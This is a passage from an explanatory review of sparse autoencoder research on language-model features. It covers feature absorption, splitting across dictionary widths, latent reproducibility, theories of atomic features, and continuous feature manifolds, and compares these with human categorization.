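For example, say the probe recognized 1,000 words that start with S and the S latents missed 200 of them. If 60 of those 200 passed the test, the rate would be 60 out of 1,000, or 6%. For letters with more than 200 misses, the researchers tested a random sample of 200.

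They chose the thresholds by looking at examples, but the exact values don't seem to matter much. In the "short" case, the largest effect was above 6 and the rest were below 0.5, so any required lead between 0.5 and 3 would have worked. The test probably undercounts absorption, because it ignores all partial absorption and words for which two latents share the absorption. It also stops working around layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B, where the model has already copied the letter from the word to the place where it writes its answer. But Shi and colleagues note that nobody has estimated how many false positives the test produces.

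Average absorption rates in Gemma Scope reached about 0.35 and were higher in wider and sparser dictionaries. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model dictionary they tested, including their own SAEs for two other small models, Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. The toy model suggests why wider dictionaries would have more absorption. A large dictionary has enough latents to include one for "short", while a small one does not, and every latent for a single word could absorb that word's first letter.

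*SAEBench* (2025), a set of eight tests for sparse dictionaries, includes a version of the absorption test that works at every layer. This version replaces the ablation with a direct measure of how much each latent contributes to the probe's direction, as *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models* (2025) explains. In Gemma Scope dictionaries with 16,000 to a million latents, scores again got worse with width. In the benchmark's own collection, going from 4,000 to 65,000 latents made absorption worse for every design except Matryoshka, which trains nested dictionaries of increasing size.

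*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* gives a reason for caution about extending this to categories other than first letters, although its dictionaries aren't ordinary SAEs. They switch whole groups of directions in GPT-2 on and off together, and the paper measured their absorption for families of concepts as well as for letters. At an L0 of 30, reducing the groups from six directions to two cut average first-letter absorption from 14.9% to 7.7%, but raised absorption for concept families from 7.9% to 19.3%. With groups of two, making the dictionary less sparse (an L0 of 240) raised the figure for families to 78.9%, while complete absorption of first letters fell from 17.3% to 7.3%.

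*C²R* (2026), which proposes a training term to reduce absorption, found that rare letters did not have more absorption in a BatchTopK SAE. Absorption rose slightly with a letter's frequency by one measure of correlation (0.40, p = 0.04) and not significantly by another (0.30, p = 0.14), and the rates for Q, J and X were below 0.1. With only 26 letters, this is weak evidence of any trend, but it counts against the idea that holes mostly affect categories that are rare in the dictionary's training data.

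### When the general latent replaces the specific ones

*HiPACE* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) uses "absorption" for the opposite outcome. In its main result, a general latent such as "fruit" replaces the latents for apple, banana and pear, whereas in the "short" case a specific latent took over from the general one.

Their model gives each child the direction v + α·rᵢ. Here v is the direction the whole family shares, rᵢ is what is peculiar to that child, and α sets how large the peculiar part is. All these directions are at right angles and have length one. An input with k children present is the sum of their directions:

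x = k·v + α·(r₁ + … + rₖ)

Each active latent costs λ, whatever its strength. Using one latent per child rebuilds x exactly and costs λk. Using only the family's latent costs λ but loses all the peculiar parts, which adds a squared error of α²k. The family's latent is therefore cheaper when:

λ > α²k/(k − 1)

Suppose a text mentions an apple, a banana and a pear, and α is 0.5. The boundary is then at λ = 0.375. Above it, at λ = 0.5, the single fruit latent has a lower loss (1.25) than three separate latents (1.5). At λ = 0.3, which is below the boundary, the separate latents have the lower loss, 0.9 compared with 1.05.

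If only one child is present, the family's latent is never the better choice, because it requires as many active latents and reconstructs the input less accurately. The formula therefore does not apply to "short", where one specific feature and its parent are present and absorption does not reduce accuracy.

Zhang and colleagues separate three things that people have called absorption:

- The *structural* notion asks whether the dictionary contains a latent aligned with the parent. This is the notion the formula addresses.
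- *Per-sample firing* concerns whether a child's latent is active on a particular input.
- *Subset skipping* means that a latent misses some members of its category, and they assign the test by Chanin and colleagues to this notion.

A dictionary can do well on one measure and badly on another. For instance, it might contain an otherwise perfect latent for the parent that doesn't activate on a third of the parent's members.

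The formula predicted the switch to within 15% in all 30 artificial settings. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because the check compared the same two strategies as the formula. Trained TopK SAEs switched within one step of the predicted point in 12 of 16 settings. In the other four, they kept the parent's latent alongside some of the children's.

Results from a real model, Pythia-160m, are mixed. The researchers preregistered a test based on which latent was strongest for each word, and it failed. The theory called for a correlation of −0.6 or lower, but they got +0.41, which they attribute mainly to differences in family size. They then developed a measure that compares how well the dictionary's directions match a family's parent and its children. On held-out families, it correlated with the theory's prediction at −0.61 in one layer and −0.91 in another. But adding a parent's direction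 to the model's activations changed its answers by the same typical amount as adding a child's. The evidence therefore concerns families as a whole and gives little indication of which single latent the model would need.

Even so, the formula suggests that the level of category a latent represents depends partly on λ. For the same features, a high λ favours a single fruit latent, while a low λ favours separate latents for apple, banana and pear, with no fruit latent. Finding only a fruit latent therefore doesn't show that fruit is the model's counterpart of the basic level in human naming.

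### Holes and misses at the edge

Absorption in a dictionary is not evidence that the model's features are fuzzy, because the training objective should produce it from crisp features. The toy features were exactly on or off, and an SAE trained on them still learned a latent that failed to fire on some examples of its feature. "Starts with S", another case of absorption, is about as well defined as a category can be. So although a bird latent that skips penguins looks like a concept organized around robins, as a human one might be, the model's bird feature could still be crisp. Absorption is not evidence of crisp features either, since fuzzy features may also occur together.

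The two explanations predict different misses. On a prototype theory, a bird latent with a cutoff should miss the least typical birds. If absorption is the cause, it should miss birds that have their own latents, however typical they are. A dictionary benefits most from a separate latent for something common and distinctive, so some of the missed birds may well be very typical. The table gives the predictions for a bird latent, using invented cases.

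| Bird | Typical? | Has its own latent? | Prediction from absorption | Prediction from a cutoff on typicality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin | Yes | Yes | Silent or weak | Active |
| Finch | Yes | No | Active | Active |
| Penguin | No | Yes | Silent or weak | Weak or silent |
| Cassowary | No | No | Active | Weak or silent |

Robins and cassowaries can separate the explanations, but penguins, the obvious example, can't. The test would also have to check what happens to the "bird" direction on each missed word, because partial absorption can look like a typicality effect. If another latent supplies the direction, as latent 1085 did for the S in "short", the miss is a hole in the "bird" latent's coverage. If the direction is hardly present in the activation, the word is at the edge of what the model represents as a bird.

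*Beyond a Bag of Features* (2026) comes fairly close to such a test. It ranks the members of everyday categories by how much their active latents overlap with those of the category's name, and compares the ranking with human typicality judgements. This comparison tests whether the dictionary as a whole reflects typicality, but not whether a bird latent fails to activate on cassowaries or robins.

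There is already evidence of both kinds of miss for first letters. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* examined the tokens that a letter's latent missed in dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B. In one TopK dictionary with 4,000 latents, the latent for S missed 682 test tokens, and other latents absorbed 486 of them. Latent 2108 alone absorbed 306, including "stasis" and "STOR", which both clearly start with S.

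But across all the dictionaries, absorption explained only 19% of the misses. Some very sparse ReLU dictionaries had no latent for the letter. In other cases, the model represented the letter weakly, as it does for Indonesian verbs with certain prefixes. In two groups of these verbs that a probe classified correctly but the letter's latent missed, other latents had absorbed only 1 of 84 and 6 of 243. So the model can represent some members of a category better than others even when the category has an exact definition. These misses look more like what a prototype theory would predict, although the cause may just be that the model saw little Indonesian.

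*A Geometric View* also found that the absorbing latents' categories only partly overlap with the letter's. Latent 2108 responds to the letters "st" anywhere in a token, including "isStatic" and "RestController", and only 56% of its tokens start with S. Others respond to a word together with its translations, such as "love", "Liebe" and "amor", which don't share a first letter. Of 7,067 absorbing latents, none was active only on tokens that activated the letter's latent, and about half of their tokens didn't start with the letter. The toy model, in which a child category sits entirely inside its parent, is therefore a simplification. One latent can take over from another on the tokens they share even when their categories only overlap, which makes holes likely in a much wider range of concepts.

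An absorbing dictionary behaves much like RULEX, the rule-plus-exception model from psychology, with "short" as a stored exception. RULEX matches this pattern more closely than prototype theory does. Chanin and colleagues don't make this comparison, and no experiment has tested it.

The analogy with human categorization also fails in an important way. People memorize exceptions because the rule gets them wrong. *A Rational Account of Categorization Based on Information Theory* (2026) describes an experiment by Smith and Minda in which each category's exception shared only one of six attributes with its own prototype and five with the other category's. "Short", by contrast, obeys the rule perfectly, and treating it separately only makes the description more compact.

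An even looser parallel is entry-level naming, as when people call a penguin a penguin before they call it a bird. Someone who recorded only the first name people gave would wrongly conclude that those people don't count penguins as birds. A researcher who reads only the active latents could make the same mistake about "short".

### Whether the model has a single S feature

Calculating any of these rates means assuming that there is something for the latent to miss. Shi and colleagues stress that they compare latents with probes that people trained on labels, not with the model's own units. *A Geometric View* similarly points out that the rate depends on a human choosing "starts with S" as the parent. Perhaps Gemma has no general feature for S. It might have one feature for words that begin with "st", another for "sh" and many for single words, each of which happens to push the model towards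 the answer S. A probe would find the direction these features share. It would then be correct for latent 6510 to leave out "short", and the supposed hole would be an artifact of the label.

The ablations partly answer this objection. Removing the component along the probe's direction from latent 1085 removed the latent's effect on the answer, so the model does use that direction when it spells "short". Latent 6510 is closely aligned with the same direction and is active on most other S words.

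Another experiment in *A is for Absorption* suggests that these latents also influence the answer on ordinary words. The researchers switched off the latent for a word's true first letter and turned on the latent for a random other letter at its average strength. With the best dictionaries, from layers 7 to 9, this often changed the model's answer to the new letter. It worked completely on some words and not at all on others, roughly as expected if other latents sometimes carried the letter.

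None of this proves that the model treats S as one unit. Many narrow features could each contain a piece of the same direction, and later layers could read their sum. The model would then use the direction on every S word without storing a general feature separately from the words. Zeroing latents on one word can't distinguish these possibilities, because it doesn't show how the model builds and reads the direction.

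The causal evidence is also limited, despite the number of dictionaries studied. Chanin and colleagues counted a word only if ablation had a large effect, but they didn't repeat the more informative control, in which they first subtracted the probe's direction, as part of their metric. The *SAEBench* version omits ablation, so a high rate means that another latent points partly along the probe's direction while the main latent is silent, but doesn't establish whether the model uses that direction.

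## Why one category gets many latents

Absorption leaves a category with a general latent that misses some members. In splitting, several narrower latents divide the category, and the general latent can disappear. Wider dictionaries tend to split categories more, so the number of latents a category gets depends partly on the width researchers chose before training. Researchers disagree about whether any width is correct.

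### From one base64 latent to three

Anthropic's 2023 study of a one-layer model introduced the term "splitting". The researchers trained dictionaries of several widths on the same layer and looked for latents that respond to base64. The dictionary with 512 latents had one, which seemed to be active on every base64 token. The dictionary with 4,096 latents had three, and the one with 16,384 had many more.

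Of the three, one responds mostly to letters and another mostly to digits. Both raise the scores of nearly the same next tokens, except that the digit latent gives much lower scores to digits. This makes sense because the tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens, would normally have joined two neighbouring digits into one token. The researchers could not explain the third latent until they noticed that it responds strongly to "ICAgICAg", which is base64 for six spaces. Its strongest examples, unlike those of the other two, contained stretches that decode to readable text.

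Other narrow latents also had their own predictions. A latent for "the" in mathematical prose favours continuations like "denominator" and "remainder", while a narrower one for "the" in writing about machine learning favours "dataset" and "classifier". This suggests that the model treats the narrower cases differently and that the distinction isn't an artefact of the wide dictionary. The splits didn't form a strict hierarchy, though, because some latents in wider dictionaries combined parts of several latents from narrower dictionaries.

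The researchers conjectured that there is an ideal set of "true features", which a dictionary of unlimited width would find. Similar true features would have similar directions, and a narrow dictionary would represent each cluster with a single, more general latent. If so, the choice of width isn't very important, because a narrow dictionary is a summary of a wide one.

### Counting the latents for a category

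The first step of the absorption test by Chanin and colleagues also measures splitting. It gives a small classifier latents one at a time, up to 15, and counts those that raise its F1 score by more than a set threshold. In one Gemma Scope dictionary for layer 0, adding a second latent sharply raised the score for the letter L, which had separate lower-case and upper-case latents, but barely changed the score for N. Dictionaries with a lower L0 split letters into more latents.

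This test works best when a category breaks into a few large pieces. If a hundred latents each covered a different 1% of the L words, each would raise F1 by at most 0.02, and the test would detect no splitting.

In *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026) looked for larger groups of latents in Llama 3 8B. They used English texts in which every word and punctuation mark has one of 17 grammatical labels, such as noun or determiner. For each label, they ranked the latents by how much a linear classifier relied on them. They then took latents from the top of the ranking until 95% of the label's tokens activated at least one of them.

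The lists contained 498 of the dictionary's 131,072 latents, and 12% of the 498 were on more than one list. A classifier that used only these latents labelled 87–89% of tokens correctly, about the same as one that used the whole dictionary. With 498 latents from outside the lists, accuracy fell to about 24%. So the information is concentrated in a small part of the dictionary, although no label corresponds neatly to a single latent.

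The groups are not very selective. Bondielli and colleagues divided each group's rate of activity on its own label by the sum of its rates on all 17 labels. A group active only on its own label would score 1, and one equally active on every label would score 0.06. The average was 0.27. A group that scores 0.27 and is active on 95% of the tokens with its own label is also active on an average of about 16% of the tokens with each other label.

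Labels that apply to a small, fixed set of words, such as determiners and conjunctions, needed fewer latents than nouns and verbs. A few latents for particular words, such as "the" and "a", could cover most determiners, so this difference doesn't show that the model has a more unified concept of a determiner than of a noun. Bondielli and colleagues read the group sizes mainly as a measure of how varied the words are. They studied only one dictionary, so it is unclear whether a smaller one would have had a single latent for nouns.

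### Moving latents between dictionaries

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* tests whether a dictionary of any width could provide a *canonical* set of units, meaning one that is unique, complete (nothing is missing) and atomic (no unit breaks into simpler ones). The researchers trained eight dictionaries for GPT-2 Small, with widths from 768 to 98,304, and compared them by moving latents from a wide dictionary into a narrow one, a method called *stitching*.

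Adding a latent that captures something new improves the narrow dictionary's reconstruction. If the dictionary already has a similar latent, the reconstruction usually gets worse, because it now contains the same information twice. The researchers could mostly predict which would happen from the decoder directions. They called a latent *novel* if its cosine similarity with every latent in the narrow dictionary was below 0.7, and a *reconstruction latent* otherwise.

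Adding the novel latents from the width-1,536 dictionary to the width-768 dictionary reduced the narrower dictionary's squared error by almost 10%. One novel latent responds to the phrase "make sure". The closest latents in the narrow dictionary have a similarity of only about 0.3 with it. The narrow dictionary's error was 3.29 on inputs with the phrase and 2.70 on other inputs, compared with 2.52 and 2.23 for the wider dictionary. Anthropic's picture of a narrow dictionary as a summary is therefore incomplete, because a narrow dictionary also leaves some things out entirely.

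Other latents in the wider dictionaries resembled two or more latents in a narrower one. The researchers explain this with a model that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six latents can have one for each colour and each shape, while one with nine can have a latent for every combination, such as "blue square". If each colour and shape is either on or off, the sparsity penalty favours the combined latents because one active latent replaces two, which is also why it favours absorption. But then no latent is active on all blue things, and the category is split across three latents. Unlike in absorption, neither feature is a parent of the other, so this can happen even to completely independent features. However, combinations require many more latents. Twenty colours and twenty shapes need 40 separate latents or 400 combined ones, which may be one reason why wide dictionaries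 split more.

The two latents for L could have the same origin. If the model represents the letter and its case separately, "lower-case L" is a combination like "blue square".

### Taking Einstein apart

To look for combined latents in a real dictionary, the researchers trained a second dictionary, a *meta-SAE*, on the decoder directions of the first. The first was a GPT-2 dictionary with 49,152 latents, and the meta-SAE had 2,304, about four of which were active on each direction. The meta-SAE split the latent for Albert Einstein into parts for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words starting with a capital E. It split the latent for the Android operating system into parts for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

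A latent can often be identified from its parts. Given descriptions of the parts, GPT-4o-mini picked the correct latent from five descriptions 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The parts also resembled the latents of an ordinary dictionary of similar width, which supports the idea that wide dictionaries contain combinations of the latents in narrow ones.

But the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions. Some of the remaining variance could be specific to Einstein. If so, the model may well have an Einstein feature whose latent has also absorbed the directions of its parent features. The list of parts also depends on the chosen width of the meta-SAE. So the experiment is good evidence that latents in wide dictionaries are often not atomic, but weaker evidence that the model has no atomic features.

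### Training the same dictionary twice

Canonical units should also reappear whenever someone repeats the training. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of dictionaries on the same data in the same order, but with different random starting weights. They matched the latents one to one to maximize average similarity. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder direction and by decoder direction gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for both.

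For Pythia 160M, a small language model, two dictionaries with 32,768 latents each shared 42% of them. For Llama 3 8B, two dictionaries with 131,072 latents each shared 30%. Even among nine dictionaries for Pythia, about 35% of each dictionary's latents had no match in any of the others. Some of these were easy to interpret, including one that responds to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. The latent paired with it in another dictionary had a similarity of only 0.10. A researcher who found that latent might reasonably take it for one of the model's concepts, then fail to find it again after retraining the dictionary.

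Agreement depends a lot on the dictionary. It fell as width and the number of active latents increased, but rose with longer training. It was also higher for ReLU dictionaries than for TopK ones. The GPT-2 dictionaries in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* used ReLU and were mostly narrower. At equal width, 94% of their latents had matches, although that comparison used only decoder directions.

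Too little training data can also make dictionaries differ. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B with a reference dictionary trained on 500 million tokens. Only 2% of latents closely matched the reference after 5 million tokens, and 29% did after 50 million. The reconstructions were already close to the reference's after 5 million, so a dictionary can reconstruct activations accurately long before its latents stabilize. But Paulo and Belrose trained the Pythia dictionaries on 8 billion tokens, so a shortage of data probably isn't the main reason those dictionaries differed.

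In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK dictionaries for GPT-2 and measured how often each latent reappeared. The average was about 75%, but most latents reappeared in either nearly every dictionary or almost none. The unstable latents were active less than half as often as the stable ones, and removing four times as many unstable latents as stable ones still did less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions. They also tended to respond to spelling. Automatic descriptions used the word "substring" for 39% of unstable latents and 11% of stable ones.

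As a group, however, the unstable latents occupied similar regions of activation space in every dictionary, even though their individual directions differed, so they weren't just noise. Two dictionaries can cover the same region with different axes, much as two maps of a town can have grids at different angles. In four dimensions, two sets of four perpendicular axes can be oriented so that every axis in one set has a similarity of only 0.5 with every axis in the other. No latent would then count as shared, although both sets cover exactly the same space.

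Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this effect with artificial features confined to a few dimensions. The evidence is less clear in GPT-2, because the unstable latents spread over about 60% of the available dimensions, and two regions that large would overlap a lot by chance. Still, their results make the disagreement between dictionaries less alarming, because most of what a dictionary contributes to the reconstruction comes from latents that other dictionaries also find.

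### The case for atomic features

Peng and colleagues offer the strongest argument that all this variation is compatible with a fixed set of features. They postulate an exact version of the linear representation hypothesis, in which each text's vector combines at most K of M fixed directions, all with positive strengths. They also assume that no combination of up to 2K directions comes close to cancelling out. Each text therefore has only one description in terms of these directions, because subtracting two different descriptions of the same vector would leave a combination of at most 2K directions that cancelled exactly.

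Their uniqueness theorem concerns rival dictionaries that also describe every vector exactly. Suppose that every set of K features occurs together, with strengths that vary freely. Then a rival dictionary must be the same as the original, apart from the order of its directions, if it meets any of these conditions:

- It has M directions and uses at most K at once.
- It uses fewer than K at once, however many directions it has.
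- It has fewer than M directions and uses fewer than 2K at once.

This argument for a definite set of features requires the features to be graded. Features that were only ever fully on or fully off would not satisfy the theorem, since each combination would produce just one vector. The "blue square" example, in which a dictionary with more directions used fewer at once, appears to contradict the argument, but a single latent for blue squares can rebuild the vector exactly only if blue and square always occur in the same proportion. If some squares are a stronger blue than others, the combined latent is wrong for most of them.

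Real dictionaries are too narrow to contain every feature and only approximate the vectors. The *recovery principle* covers this case. Let pᵢ be the share of texts in which feature i is active, and let T(m) be the sum of these shares for all features except the m most common. A dictionary with m latents that is close enough to optimal recovers feature i whenever:

pᵢ ≥ C·T(m)

The constant C doesn't depend on m or M. As the dictionary gets wider, T(m) shrinks, so rarer features pass the test while the common ones remain. On the atomic theory, a narrow dictionary contains some of the true features, whereas Anthropic conjectured that it replaces several true features with a vaguer one.

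The guarantee is fairly weak. If the i-th most common feature occurs in proportion to 1/i², the number of features certain to be recovered grows only with the square root of the dictionary's width, m, so guaranteeing twice as many requires a dictionary four times as wide. In simulations, dictionaries recovered far more features than guaranteed. The principle also assumes that the researcher has set the number of active latents correctly and that no feature always occurs with another.

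Parents and children break that last assumption, so Peng and colleagues prove a separate version for families of one parent and two children. It guarantees that the latents are active on the right inputs, but not that their directions are right. It also allows a child to be stronger than its parent. This rules out complete absorption, because a merged latent would then add too much of the parent's direction on some inputs, and the dictionary can't subtract the excess.

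### Testing the atomic theory

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two embedding models, Gemini Embedding 2 and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B. At width 4,096, 72.6% of the directions for Gemini and 69.4% for Nemotron had matches in all five wider dictionaries.

Two latents with matching directions can do different jobs. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* proves that two latents can have identical directions but never be active on the same input. In its model of splitting, each child latent keeps the parent's direction, so matching by direction would wrongly suggest that the parent is still present. The similarity between the parent's activations and a child's is √s, where s is the child's share of the parent's total squared activation. A child with a quarter of the total scores 0.5, and one with half scores 0.71.

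Peng and colleagues also matched latents by the correlation of their activations, again with a threshold of 0.7. This gave 59.7% for Gemini and 66.4% for Nemotron. So most of the surviving latents are more than small fragments, although a latent that had lost almost half of its category could still meet the threshold.

The second prediction was that dictionaries trained on different texts should share the features that are common in both. The researchers separated Wikipedia-based data from the rest, for example, and made another split at random. Between 26% and 59% of the dictionary directions had matches across datasets. For principal component analysis, a standard method that finds the directions along which data vary most, the figure never exceeded 15%, and the median was 1%. So the overlap isn't just due to the datasets being similar.

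The third prediction was that a parent latent lost to splitting should return in a wide enough dictionary. The table shows the share of inputs with each two-letter prefix that activated the latent for the prefix "a" in Gemini dictionaries.

| Width | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| 2,048 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 131,072 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

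At width 2,048, three other latents covered most of the "ab", "ap" and "as" inputs. Peng and colleagues explain this pattern by comparing latents to molecules made of atomic features. Suppose a model has features for pets, dogs and cats. With one latent for these features, the dictionary learns a blend that is active on all pets. With two, it learns "pet and dog" and "pet and cat", so no single latent covers all pets. With three, it can learn a separate latent for each feature, so one latent covers all pets again.

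But the researchers also raised the number of active latents with width, from 32 in the narrowest dictionaries to 128 in the two widest. When they allowed 128 in the narrower dictionaries too, the dip disappeared. They conclude that splitting may be mainly due to allowing too few active latents. That conclusion still favors the atomic theory, but it means the return of the "a" latent is not clear evidence of an effect of width.

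The explanation also seems to conflict with the results from Pythia. If dictionaries split features because too few latents can be active, allowing more active latents should make separate training runs agree more, but Paulo and Belrose found that they agreed less. The two results are compatible if the Pythia dictionaries already had too many active latents, but nobody knows the correct number for either model.

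The falling agreement at greater widths is less of a problem, because the recovery principle predicts that the number of stable latents will grow, but not that their share will. If 42% of the latents were shared in a dictionary of 32,768 and 30% in one four times as wide, the wider one would still have almost three times as many shared latents.

In the molecule explanation, Peng and colleagues treat the latents of their widest dictionary as atoms and write those of narrower dictionaries as sums of them. The meta-SAE experiment does the opposite, writing latents from a wide dictionary as sums of parts that resemble the latents of a narrow one. Since directions can be added and subtracted either way, neither calculation alone shows which latents are basic. The persistence of so many latents across widths and datasets is better evidence for atoms, because an arbitrary division of the space would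 not explain it.

All of this evidence comes from embedding models, but most of the evidence for splitting comes from the internal layers of language models, where each token has its own vector and the model is still computing its answer. Peng and colleagues suggest testing those layers next.

### Width, cluster number and the basic level

Widening a dictionary is only partly like adding clusters to a psychological model. In the varying abstraction model, for instance, each member of a category belongs to only one cluster, so adding clusters makes them smaller. Latents can overlap, so a wider dictionary can add specific latents and keep the general ones.

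Peng and colleagues compared their dictionaries with k-means, a method that assigns each item to the nearest of a fixed number of cluster centres. As the number of clusters increased, all of them became smaller. The wider dictionaries, however, had about as many broad latents as the narrower ones, plus many more specific ones. The widest Gemini dictionary contained 114,762 parent-child pairs, including a chain from food to potatoes to hash browns. In these models, at least, a wide dictionary is more like a vocabulary that includes "furniture", "chair" and "kitchen chair" than a finer set of clusters.

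Psychologists also have a better way to choose the number of clusters, because they can test which number best predicts people's answers. SUSTAIN adds a labelled cluster only when the existing ones lead to a mistake. Training a dictionary, by contrast, adds detail wherever it reduces the loss, even if the model's output doesn't depend on that detail.

If one width were special in the way the basic level is in human naming, some measure should be best at that width and worse at narrower and wider ones. Reconstruction error can't identify such a width, because in the GPT-2 dictionaries it fell at every step, from 2.72 at width 768 to 1.14 at width 98,304, while L0 stayed between about 35 and 44. Gregory Murphy raised a similar objection to cue validity as a measure of the basic level.

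Tests with labelled categories don't point to a special width either. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* reports how well the best single latent in each dictionary predicted labels such as a review's sentiment or a text's language. The effect of width differed by dataset, and the paper recommends choosing a width to suit the task. In the embedding models, one of the two largest widths did best at every level of the hierarchies, which doesn't suggest a privileged middle level.

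Dictionary width may be the wrong place to look for a basic level, because people know several levels of category at once and use the basic one first. The closest equivalent in a model would be the level that, among latents in the same dictionary, affects the model's output most or is represented earliest. None of these studies tested for that.

### Real subtypes and arbitrary pieces

Some splits follow differences that matter to the model. For example, the base64 latent for digits has different predictions from the latent for letters, and the tokenizer explains why. The two latents for L also follow a simple rule, and Chanin and colleagues point out that a researcher may want one latent for the letter or two, depending on the purpose. They did not test whether the model uses the two cases differently.

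An easy description doesn't prove that a piece is real, as the latent for Supreme Court citations shows, and neither does reappearing in every dictionary. If the training objective rewards a combination like "blue square", every training run may produce a latent for it, even if the model represents colour and shape separately. A stronger test would change the colour, keep the shape fixed, and check whether the model's output changes in the same way for squares, circles and triangles. If it does, the model probably has one feature for blue that the dictionary has split.

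A split is arbitrary in another way when different training runs divide the same region along different axes. The pieces may still help reconstruct activations, but which pieces a run learns depends on its random starting weights, so it makes more sense to study the region as a whole. Where the cuts fall can also be arbitrary when a concept varies continuously, even if every dictionary covers the same range.

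## Continuous concepts and the pieces dictionaries cut them into

Colour is the standard example of a continuous concept. Hue changes gradually from green to blue with no natural break, yet English speakers cover the range with a few words. They mostly agree about the best examples of each colour and disagree about the hues in between. *A reinforcement-learning approach to efficient communication* points out that nearly all English speakers would call a supermarket tomato red, but they may disagree about whether something is turquoise or blue.

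### Colour words and their borders

In 1969, Brent Berlin and Paul Kay published a comparison of colour words in 20 languages. They proposed that a language with two basic colour words divides dark from light, that a third word is always for red, and that a fourth is for yellow or green. Speakers of different languages tended to choose similar best examples of a colour but disagreed more about where it ended.

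Colour words can affect how people tell colours apart, an effect psychologists call *categorical perception*. Russian has separate basic words for lighter and darker blue. Jonathan Winawer and colleagues found in 2007 that Russian speakers distinguished two blues faster when the blues had different names, while English speakers showed no such advantage. The advantage disappeared when the Russian speakers silently rehearsed digits at the same time. This suggests that the border between the two blues comes at least partly from the words.

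Noga Zaslavsky and three colleagues proposed in 2018 that colour words strike an efficient balance between simplicity and precision. As *Cultural evolution via iterated learning and communication explains efficient color naming systems* (2023) explains, the *complexity* of a naming system is how much information a word carries about what the speaker has in mind, I(M; W). Its *accuracy*, I(W; U), reflects how closely the listener's idea of the colour matches the speaker's. An efficient system makes this quantity as small as possible:

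I(M; W) − β·I(W; U)

The number β sets how much accuracy matters. Blurred borders reduce complexity, which is the amount of information a word carries about what the speaker has in mind. Suppose a language has two colour words that people use equally often. If every colour has one name, a word carries 1 bit. If half the colours are borderline and speakers name those at random, it carries only 0.5 bits. The listener loses little, because neither word describes a borderline colour well. *Semantic categories of artifacts and animals reflect efficient coding* (2019) lists this explanation of soft categories and inconsistent naming as one of the theory's main results.

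The best naming rule has a form much like the similarity rules in psychological models:

P(word | colour) ∝ P(word)·exp(−β·d)

Here d is how far the listener's idea of the colour would be from the speaker's if the speaker used the word. The speaker is equally likely to use two words that are equally common and fit a colour equally well. A larger β makes the border steeper, but no finite β makes it perfectly sharp.

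Zaslavsky and colleagues tested the theory on the World Color Survey, which covers 110 nonindustrialized societies, and found that the languages came close to the theoretical limit. *Communicative Efficiency or Iconic Learning* reproduced this result. In *Communicating artificial neural networks develop efficient color-naming systems*, Chaabouni, Kharitonov and colleagues (2021) trained networks to play a colour-discrimination game, and the networks developed naming systems about as efficient as human ones. This efficiency depended on the networks communicating in discrete symbols. People may therefore have colour categories because they have to choose between separate words, even if they perceive hue as continuous.

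### Days, years and temperatures inside a language model

A language model also has to choose between separate words, but it could represent hue or temperature continuously inside. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues looked for such representations in Llama 3.1 8B. They gave the model sentences that differed mainly in one quantity, such as the temperature outside, and recorded the layer 19 activation vector at the last token. They used principal component analysis to see what shapes the vectors formed.

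| Quantity | Sentences | Shape of the activations |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 150 | line |
| Day of the week | 420 | circle |
| Year | 199 | helix |
| Colour, given as a hex code | about 900 | paraboloid (a bowl) |

In each case, nearby points had similar meanings. Researchers call these shapes *feature manifolds*. A manifold can span more dimensions than the number of coordinates needed to locate a point on it. For instance, one number gives a position on a circle, but the circle spans two dimensions.

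To test whether the model uses the shapes, Bhalla and colleagues moved its activations along them. For temperature, they took a sentence from the middle of the range and changed its activation vector step by step, following the average positions of colder and warmer sentences. At each step, they measured the probabilities of words such as "freezing", "chilly", "warm" and "hot". The probabilities changed smoothly and predictably.

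Some smoothness is guaranteed because a network's output is a continuous function of its activations. But the output could still have changed abruptly, as it did when Miao and colleagues gradually removed latents from a model of three-dimensional objects. The experiment's main limitation is that its sentences came from fixed templates. It shows that the model can use a continuous scale when a sentence gives a number, but not that the model uses the same scale when a novel describes a warm evening.

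### Why a dictionary tiles a circle

Suppose a feature can take any position on a circle of radius 1. Latents can't have negative strengths, but four of them, pointing east, north, west and south, can rebuild every point exactly. Adding more latents wouldn't improve accuracy, but it would allow sparser descriptions. A point to the north-east needs strength 0.71 from each of two latents, a total of 1.41, while a single latent pointing north-east could represent it with strength 1.

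With n evenly spaced latents and the best choice of strengths, the average total strength needed to rebuild the points exactly is:

tan(π/n) / (π/n)

The table also gives the average squared error when only the nearest latent is active, which matters more for designs that limit the number of active latents.

| Latents on the circle | Average total strength | Average squared error with one active |
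|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.27 | 0.18 |
| 8 | 1.05 | 0.05 |
| 24 | 1.01 | 0.006 |

If λ is 0.1, going from 4 to 24 latents cuts the average penalty from 0.127 to 0.101. A real encoder can only approximate these ideal strengths, but adding latents still tends to lower the penalty. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained ReLU SAEs on points from a circle and found that the loss kept falling slightly until the SAE had dozens of latents. Each latent was active on one arc. This is *tiling*, in which each of many latents covers one stretch of a continuous range.

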